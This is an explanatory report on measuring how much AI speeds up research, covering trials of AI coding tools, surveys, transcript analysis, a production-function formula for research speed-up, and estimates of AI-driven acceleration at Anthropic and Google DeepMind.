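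Doubling the number of ideas a model generates may not double the number of useful ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers in four areas of AI published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals barely improved the match. Reviewers also expected AI proposals to succeed less often, scoring them 50 out of 100 against 71 for the published work. But most of the models were small, and the human ideas came from finished papers, so the researchers had already had a chance to improve them through experiments.

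*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on the results of past papers and given a search tool. It picked the better-performing of two ideas 77 per cent of the time, and it beat human experts on NLP ideas. Models without this training did no better than guessing. This suggests that even a fairly old model can learn to choose between ideas if it has enough past results to train on, but few fields outside AI can supply them in such a convenient form.

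### How to test an idea generator

The following procedure avoids most of the problems above:

1. Fix the outcome in advance. Decide what will count as success, such as beating the best existing method by a stated margin, and register it publicly. The margin matters. In one group of four similar experiments that Kanke reports, all the results supported the hypothesis, but three passed a threshold of 5 percentage points and the fourth failed because its threshold was 8.
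2. Collect human ideas on the same topics. Ask researchers for ideas they would really pursue, not ones they think up for the test.
3. Test choice separately from generation. Take some of the ideas that the generator ranks highest and a random sample of the rest. If both groups do equally well, its ranking is useless.
4. Hide the source, and check that it stays hidden. In the review by Zhong and colleagues, 86 per cent of the reviews of AI proposals correctly labelled them as AI-generated.
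5. Assign ideas at random to people of similar skill, give them equal time and money, and record every change they make. Count an idea that proves impossible to carry out as a failure.
6. Judge the finished work, not the description. In a blind test of 26 pairs by Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a judge that saw only the text preferred an untested rewrite to the idea researchers had actually carried out in ten of the pairs.
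7. Count ideas, not reviews, and run enough of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a human lead as large as the one in the execution study (0.56 points overall), a new study would need roughly 80 projects in each group. This assumes that finished projects vary about as much as the proposals did. At 103 hours each, that is more than 16,000 hours of work.
8. Report successes per hour of work, including the time people spend reading and rejecting ideas. A generator with a high hit rate can still slow a laboratory down if someone has to read 4,000 proposals to find the good ones.

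## Measuring the time saved on coding and analysis

Testing an idea usually means writing code. In the liver example, coding and analysis take four of the 42 months, and in machine learning the experiment itself is a program. Many studies, mostly of professional software developers, have measured how much AI speeds up programming. Their results range from about a fifth slower to 13 times as fast.

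The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in this research, and a typical study uses about five of them. They also found that studies relying on people's impressions reported positive results more often than studies using objective measurements.

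The simplest measure is the task speed-up, defined here as the average time without AI divided by the average time with it. A figure below 1 means that AI slowed the work down. Comparable averages are hard to get because people who repeat a task have learned from their first attempt, and because people tend to use AI for the tasks it is good at. A randomised trial avoids these problems by randomly selecting which tasks people do with AI.

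### Experienced developers took longer with AI

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

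The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, a speed-up factor of 0.84. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI on their speed, even after the study. Before the tasks, they expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent, respectively. The developers were fairly good, however, at judging which tasks would take longest, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

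Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They were also hard to speed up because they already knew their projects well, having worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best.

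The trial was small, and the developers reported their own times, but other ways of measuring and analysing them gave similar results. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. They think AI could still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and many scientists' scripts fit that description.

### Company trials found more work completed

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as developers typed. The trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave some developers or teams access to Copilot before others. The main measure was the number of pull requests completed each week. A pull request is a batch of code submitted for colleagues to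 review and add to the project.

Developers who used Copilot completed about 26 per cent more pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be between 6 and 46 per cent. The estimates for the three companies were 27, 18 and 54 per cent, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant on its own. A fourth trial, which Accenture abandoned after large layoffs, suggested a fall in output. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21 per cent.

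The 26 per cent applies to people who took up the tool because they were offered it. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues adjusted for incomplete uptake. For example, if half of a group starts using a tool and the whole group's output rises by 10 per cent, the rise among users is about 20 per cent. In the early months at Microsoft and Accenture, pull requests rose by about 5 per cent across everyone offered access, whether or not they used it, and that rise could be due to chance.

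These trials ran from September 2022 to December 2023, spanning GPT-4's release, so they are a better guide to the coding help available in GPT-4's time than METR's trial of later models. A gain of about a quarter is useful but far less than a doubling. But that figure may understate how much GPT-4 could help a programmer, because GPT-4 could explain code and answer questions as well as complete lines.

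### Why the two results differ

The trial with the newer models found the worse result, so better AI does not explain the gap. The developers' experience probably explains part of it. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39 per cent among developers who had joined more recently and by 13 per cent among those who had been there longer, although the difference could be due to chance. METR's developers were like the second group, but knew one project unusually well. Having little room to improve can explain a small gain but not a loss, so the time spent checking and correcting AI output must also have mattered.

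The two studies also measured different things. METR's developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so the amount of work stayed roughly the same. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and that count can rise without any extra work if developers split the same change into smaller pieces. They argue that company habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable, but they could not check this directly.

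Becker and colleagues found evidence that counting output can mislead. With AI, their developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take without it. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, so the developers wrote roughly a quarter more lines per hour worked. Counting lines would therefore have suggested a clear gain in productivity, even though AI slowed the developers down.

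Still, counting is unlikely to account for all of the gain at the companies. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task, which fixed the amount of work. Those with AI took about 21 per cent less time, a speed-up of 1.27, though the confidence interval was wide. An earlier trial by Sida Peng and colleagues found that AI cut the time by more than half, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and the training data probably contained many similar programs.

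### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) gives the results and the researchers' reasons for not trusting them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speed-up |
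|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% longer | 1.04 |

The second trial covered more than 800 tasks, but both of its intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where the first trial had suggested that AI would help more. Their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers' gain, but the intervals are so wide that the difference may be due to chance.

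The bigger problem was that the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

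Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on eight of them and 60 per cent on the other two, which is 16 per cent overall. If the developer keeps the two with the larger saving out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5 per cent, however carefully the other eight are assigned to be done with or without AI.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they could not say how long either had taken. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. Assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. The same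 would apply to assigning whole laboratories.

### Asking people and reading their transcripts

Surveys can estimate the time saved without taking AI away from anyone. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, of whom 200 were researchers, academics or doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of the work, such as how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

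These answers are probably too high. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown in another group. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

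Transcripts, which record what a user and an AI agent did in a session, provide evidence that doesn't depend on memory. METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR divided these estimates by the time each person spent, which gave ratios from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

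METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit. They leave out meetings and everything else that people did without the agent. In METR's example, a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, which is 2.5 times the normal speed rather than four. GPT-5's estimates of how long the work would take also tended to be longer than people's. The measured time with AI may be too low as well, because METR counted only ten-minute periods in which the person had typed something. Half an hour spent reading to check a result, without typing, would not count.

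The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running agents in parallel could be a real advantage that trials miss if they time one task at a time, or the extra agents could have been doing less important work.

### Time saved, work done and value

People change what they work on when some tasks become quicker. An analyst who can make an interactive chart in ten minutes may make five, although none would have been worth a day's work before. The time saved on those charts is large, but their value may be small. In one sample of eight pieces of AI-assisted work from METR's transcript study, the equivalent of 3.5 would not have been done without AI.

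METR (2026) separates three ways of measuring the gain, based on the tasks a person did before AI, the tasks the person does now, and the value of the work. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still divides the day equally between documents and pull requests, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

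The old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33. The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.5. To measure value, METR assumes that documents and pull requests are worth more in combination:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

Value rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41. The three figures differ much more if a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one.

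| Gain measured by | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value of the work | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Time for the new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The gain in value lies between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that people know this. But the example shows how one person could truthfully report both a threefold gain in speed and a twofold gain in value.

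Data from software companies show a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and found that commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete code and by 180 per cent once developers had autonomous agents too. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the increase was only 50 per cent for projects and 30 per cent for software releases. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. METR (2026) has tried to work out how much more research value a researcher at Anthropic creates by producing eight times as much code.

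Code review seems to be one reason for the gap. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents increased the lines of code written by 30 per cent. Finished work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes to a larger share of the code. Neither of these studies assigned the tools at random, so firms and developers that adopted them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

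### How each method can mislead

The table shows the main results on the same scale, where 1 means no change. The figure based on output counts is a ratio of work completed, not time taken.

| Method | Result | Main source of bias | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with people's own tasks | 0.84 in early 2025; 1.04 and 1.22 in the follow-up | People who rely on AI stay away or hold back the tasks it helps with most | Too low |
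| Trial with one set task | 1.27 at Google | The task may suit AI better than everyday work does | Often too high |
| Survey | 3 for speed, 1.4 to 2 for value | People misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI | Too high |
| Transcripts | 1.5 to 13 | They cover only work that people chose to give to AI, some of it unimportant | Too high |
| Output count | 1.26 in the company trials | AI can make code longer, and people can split work into smaller pieces | Usually too high, but too low if quality improves |

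The results also come from different years, and the trials that found little or no gain tested older tools than the survey and the transcripts covered. The results are therefore not upper and lower bounds on a single true value. The tools of 2026 probably save time on many coding tasks, but no trial in the table has reliably measured how much.

### From software to scientific code

Research code differs from commercial software in ways that could make AI more or less useful. A scientist often writes a short script from scratch, in a language picked up informally, and needs it to work once. METR's developers were maintaining large programs they knew well, so their slowdown is probably weak evidence about how AI affects work on such a script. In a trial by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproduced published results about twice as fast with an agent, which supports a larger gain. But they could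 check their results against a published number, and a scientist analysing new data can't.

Commercial software also has users who complain when it fails, whereas an error in an analysis may go unnoticed. Suppose the liver team's script swaps the labels of the treated and untreated mice. The graph would show the opposite of the protein's real effect, and the team might spend a year on experiments based on the mistake.

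In *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era*, which discusses training for particle physicists, Alimena (2026) points out that tests written by AI can miss an error for the same reason the AI made it. She also describes an experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers programmed with and without AI. With AI, the median share of the task they completed more than doubled. But their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent, and researchers who understand code less well are less likely to spot mistakes in it.

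Suppose AI saves the liver team five days of coding, and an undetected error would waste a year, or about 220 working days. The team would lose time on average if AI raised the chance of such an error by more than about 2.3 percentage points (5 / 220). AI could also lower that chance by finding mistakes in code that people wrote. Studies that time only the writing of code miss both effects.

To measure the time saved on scientific code, a trial should therefore stop the clock only when the result has passed a check that doesn't depend on the AI. Alimena suggests several, including comparing the output with that of a trusted program and running the code on a case whose answer is known. The liver team could run its script on invented data in which the treated mice are healthier, and see whether the graph shows that. The time with AI should include the hours spent on that check and any days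 spent later tracing an error it missed.

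## Working out how much a whole research programme speeds up

A researcher who codes twice as fast doesn't do research twice as fast, because coding is only part of the job. The overall speedup depends on how much of the job is coding and whether the researcher can use the saved time well. A short formula combines these two factors. AI companies are a good place to check it, because they have the newest models and record how much code their staff produce.

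### From a faster task to faster research

Suppose a researcher divides a fixed amount of time between two kinds of work. AI speeds up one kind, such as reading, by a factor g, the task speed-up. Before AI, that kind took a share β of the time and the other took 1 − β. We want to find U, the research speed-up.

Economists describe how different kinds of work combine into output with a production function. A common one is

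Y = [β·a^ρ + (1 − β)·b^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, a is the amount of work that AI assists, and b is the amount of other work. We set a and b to 1 before AI, so Y also starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. When σ is 0, more of one kind can't make up for less of the other at all.

Once AI arrives, the researcher may want to divide the time differently. If the assisted work now takes a share s of the time, then

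a = g·s/β and b = (1 − s)/(1 − β)

The best division is the one at which an extra minute adds the same amount to Y whichever kind of work it goes to. Setting the two gains equal gives

s/(1 − s) = [β/(1 − β)]·g^(σ−1)

Putting this value of s back into the expression for Y gives the research speed-up:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

The same algebra shows that a/b = g^σ. For example, if AI makes reading three times as fast, the ratio of reading to other work stays the same when σ is 0 and triples when σ is 1.

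With σ = 0, the formula becomes

U = 1 / (1 − β + β/g)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that the part of a program that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. The liver project is an example, because 33 of its 42 months remained however fast the reading, coding and writing became.

At σ = 1 the formula can't be used directly, because it would mean dividing by zero. But when σ is very close to 1, g^(σ−1) is almost exactly 1 + (σ − 1)·ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula then approaches

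U = g^β

which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. METR's example of an engineer who spends half the day on pull requests fits both formulas. When pull requests became twice as fast, the old tasks took 1.33 times less time (σ = 0) and the value of the work rose by a factor of 1.41 (σ = 1).

### Reading and ideas at a fifth of research time

Suppose reading papers and coming up with ideas take 20 per cent of research time, and AI makes both three times as fast. The formula gives these results:

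| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on reading and ideas, with AI | 7.7% | 12.6% | 20% |
| Amount of reading and idea generation | 1.15 times | 1.89 times | 3 times |
| Amount of all other work | 1.15 times | 1.09 times | unchanged |
| Research speed-up | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Limit if reading and ideas took no time | 1.25 | 1.56 | none |

Each value of σ corresponds to a different assumption about what extra reading is worth. At σ = 0, every project needs a fixed amount of reading and gains nothing from more, so the researcher uses the saved time to do more projects of the same kind. At σ = 0.5, extra reading still helps, perhaps by showing that someone has already run a planned experiment, but the benefit shrinks quickly. At σ = 1, tripling the amount of reading raises output by the same percentage however much the researcher has already read. The "none" in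 the last row follows from that assumption and is not a forecast, because the assumption can't hold without limit, or a laboratory could make any discovery by reading alone.

For a threefold task speed-up, the choice of σ makes little difference. The gain is between 15 and 25 per cent in every case, far less than a doubling. The choice matters far more when the task speed-up is very large.

The 20 per cent is an assumption. The surveys of researchers' time described earlier can't confirm it because none gives a separate share for reading and ideas.

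In the invented liver project, reading and choosing a question take three of 42 months, or 7 per cent. If we leave out peer review, replication and the four months of waiting to start, the share rises to 13 per cent. At 7 per cent, doing these tasks three times as fast would speed up research by a factor of only 1.05 at σ = 0 and 1.08 at σ = 1. A theorist who runs no experiments might spend far more than a fifth of their time on reading and ideas.

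In this formula, g has to be the overall speedup across all the assisted work. If AI makes half the reading ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, total reading time falls from 100 hours to 55, so g is about 1.8. The formula also measures speed at constant quality, so it leaves out any gain from choosing better experiments.

### How fast the tasks must become to double research

The formula also works in reverse. The next table gives the task speed-up needed for a research speed-up of 2.

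| Share of research time that AI speeds up | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Impossible | Impossible | 32 |
| 50% | Only if the tasks took no time | 5.8 | 4 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

If AI helps with only a fifth of the work, no plausible speed-up of that fifth doubles the pace of research. If it helps with four-fifths, making that part about two and a half times as fast is enough, and σ hardly matters. So the share of the work a model can help with is usually a better guide to whether it could substantially speed up a field than how fast it does its best task.

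By this calculation, tools of GPT-4's generation would much less than double the speed of research. Developers in the Copilot trials completed about 26 per cent more pull requests. If the extra pull requests were as useful as the others, a researcher who spends half the time coding would do research about 1.12 times as fast at σ = 1. The liver team spends four of 42 months on coding and analysis, so doing that work 1.26 times as fast would save less than a month, about 2 per cent of the project. GPT-4 could also help with reading and writing, which would raise both figures somewhat. But even if the team did all nine months of reading, choosing, coding and writing three times as fast, the project would still take 36 months, a speed-up of 1.17.

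### Waiting for mice, patients and chips

So far the formula has covered only the time people spend working. Much of a project may pass while they wait for something else. If waiting takes a share w of the calendar, and the active work speeds up by U, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/U)

If waiting takes up half of a project's time, speeding up the active work by a factor of 1.19, the middle figure for reading and ideas, speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.09.

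Clinical trials are an extreme case, because doctors may have to follow patients for years to see whether a drug works. Suppose a drug programme lasts ten years, six of them in trials. If AI made everything except the trials twice as fast, the programme would take eight years, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If the other work took no time at all, the programme would still take six years, a speed-up of 1.67 times. For a larger speed-up, AI would have to shorten the trials or let the company skip some.

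A laboratory can fill the waiting time with other projects, but only until it runs out of cages, microscopes or money.

In AI research, the scarce equipment is mostly computing power, or compute. A researcher may prepare an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but the training run still needs its share of the company's chips. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a rough rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

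progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With the same amount of compute, researchers who worked twice as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the rate of progress, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

The rule assumes that labour and compute can substitute for each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1. For example, researchers with time to spare might design smaller experiments that answer the same question. If substitution were harder, speeding up researchers would help less. If every idea needed a training run of fixed size, speeding them up would not help at all once the chips were fully in use.

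### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

AI companies can test this reasoning because so much of their research is programming. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the company's shared codebase per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

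Kwa asked what the eightfold rise implies about researchers' total output. He used the same formula, but began from the amount of code produced, because the time saved per hour of coding is unknown. The rise in the amount of code, M, is the quantity a defined above:

M = g·s/β = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI (β = 0.5) and that AI did not help with anything else. For each value of σ, he could then work out how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, and what that implies for U.

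| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The research speed-up stays close to 2.8 even though the other columns vary widely. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else (low σ), researchers would spend less time coding, so coding must have become extremely fast for output to rise eightfold, which frees almost all of their old coding time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute for other work (high σ), researchers would move most of their time into coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would be enough to produce the same output.

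The figures also help to estimate σ. If σ were 0, researchers would write more code only in step with their other work, so they could at most double their code, and an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that coding has become less than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17 per cent of their time on it. If both are true, σ is at least 0.5. This estimate is for coding at one AI company, and σ could be quite different for reading or idea generation in biology.

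That the result is so insensitive to σ is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effect of σ on U is proportional, near σ = 1, to

−ln M + (ln M)²/2

This equals zero when M is about 7.4, close to the reported 8. For a much larger rise in code output, the answer would depend heavily on σ. If output had risen fortyfold, the same method would give a research speed-up of 3.6 at σ = 0.5 and 11 at σ = 2.

The assumed share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. At σ = 1, an eightfold rise speeds up research by a factor of 1.9 if coding took 30 per cent of the time, and 4.3 if it took 70 per cent. The estimate falls below 2 if coding took less than a third of the time. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time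 before and after they had coding agents.

### What eight times as many lines are worth

The calculation also treats every new line of code as worth as much as an old one. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and Kwa considers three reasons it might be too high.

AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers seem to have written between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. The range is wide because only ten developers had tasks of both kinds. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4. He doubts that wordier code explains much more than that, because AI probably already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was only 2.5 times the old level. That figure then rose to 5.8 times in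 the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second, although he had heard that the newer models' code was not much longer.

People may also use AI to write code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. The formula accounts for diminishing returns to code, but only if people stop when writing more is worth less than something else they could do. Kwa's third reason is that they may not stop, because coding with an agent is often more fun than coding used to be.

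AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa made a second version of the calculation to allow for this and got 2.3 to 2.7. Combining that result with his figure for wordier code gave 1.8 to 2.1. His central guess is 2.5.

His METR colleague Nate Rush agreed that a twofold research speed-up is plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single number. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. At σ = 1, the research speed-up would then be about 1.6.

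Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because he assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic sensibly expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, given how far developers overestimated their gains in METR's trial.

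A speedup of about 1.6 to 3 times seems fair for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026, if coding did take about half of their time. Even 1.6 times is well above anything the studies from GPT-4's time found.

### What holds Anthropic back now

Faster coding can also create a new bottleneck. If an engineer spends an hour a day reviewing other people's code and the amount of code rises eightfold, the reviews take the whole eight-hour day unless reviewing also gets faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic and connects it to Amdahl's law.

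Anthropic has responded by having Claude review every proposed change before anyone merges it. The company tested this review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. That is valuable, but the review would have missed the rest, so it can't replace the other checks on its own.

People also still set the direction of the research. Anthropic writes that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.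 People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic argues that research could still speed up a great deal even if Claude never learns to choose problems well. In the company's view, most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and setting the direction is only a small fraction of the work. On that view, β could exceed 90 per cent, which would raise the limit under Amdahl's law from 1.25 to at least 10. But by Greenblatt's rule, researchers who worked ten times as fast with the same chips would speed up overall progress only about 3.5 times.

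The argument is reasonable for AI engineering, where an agent can try a change and see the result on a computer. It would fit the liver project much less well, because getting from a choice of direction to a result there includes fourteen months of experiments on cells and mice. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar division of opinion about AI companies' own use of AI. Some observers see it as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, and others as a mundane extension of existing tools.

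### "Well short of" a doubling

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a lower estimate of its overall speedup than its code figures might suggest. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, says the acceleration from AI was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall pace. It adds that the gains were mostly in engineering execution, not research judgement.

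Kwa thinks the two figures differ mainly because his 2.83 is the factor by which researchers work faster, while Anthropic was estimating the pace of the company's progress, which also depends on compute. Greenblatt's rule turns 2.83 into 1.77 and Kwa's central guess of 2.5 into about 1.66.

The dates explain a little more of the difference. The system card came out in April, after a quarter in which code per person was 5.8 times the old level. For that quarter, Kwa's simplest formula gives a research speed-up of 2.4 and overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. If Rush is right about the quality of the code, the overall figure would be about 1.3 even for the second quarter. "Well short of" a doubling describes 1.3 better than 1.6, but Anthropic has not published how it made its estimate, so we can't choose between them.

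Even a speed-up of 1.77 times would fall short of a sustained doubling. Total progress could still speed up by more than that, because the companies are also buying chips. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by the same rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. An outsider who saw Anthropic's models improving faster could easily credit Claude with gains that came from new data centres.

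Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) used a different kind of measurement, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership by AI, to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none was fully autonomous.

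To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Using Claude as the judge could bias the level in either direction, but the same bias would affect the change from February to August less.

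The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but that share isn't itself a speed-up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work without taking any of people's time, and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work. It could also be lower, because people still supervise the tasks Claude leads, and because some tasks in the July records may have been done only because AI made them easy. One example of such work is Claude's 800 fixes in April for one class of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic lists them among work that would not otherwise have happened, so counting them as four years of progress would greatly exaggerate their effect on its research.

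### No significant acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

AI nevertheless writes over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, according to figures from the same safety report cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

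These figures fit the formula better than they may seem to, because the share of code that AI writes is not the share of time it saves. An engineer who spends an hour explaining a change, correcting the first attempt and testing the second may have saved very little time, even if AI typed every line. Suppose the 12 per cent of changes that needed no repeated guidance took no human time, the rest took as long as before, and coding was half of the job. Research would then speed up by a factor of only about 1.06. AI must save some time on the guided changes too, so the true figure is probably higher, but the share of code written by AI doesn't show how much higher.

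When a company rarely releases large models, even steady progress shows up as jumps. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an outside comparison of models, gave Gemini 4 Argon 53 points on a general index, 23 more than the previous Google model of its class. Google hadn't released a model of that class for more than seven months, and a smaller model it released in the meantime scored 41.

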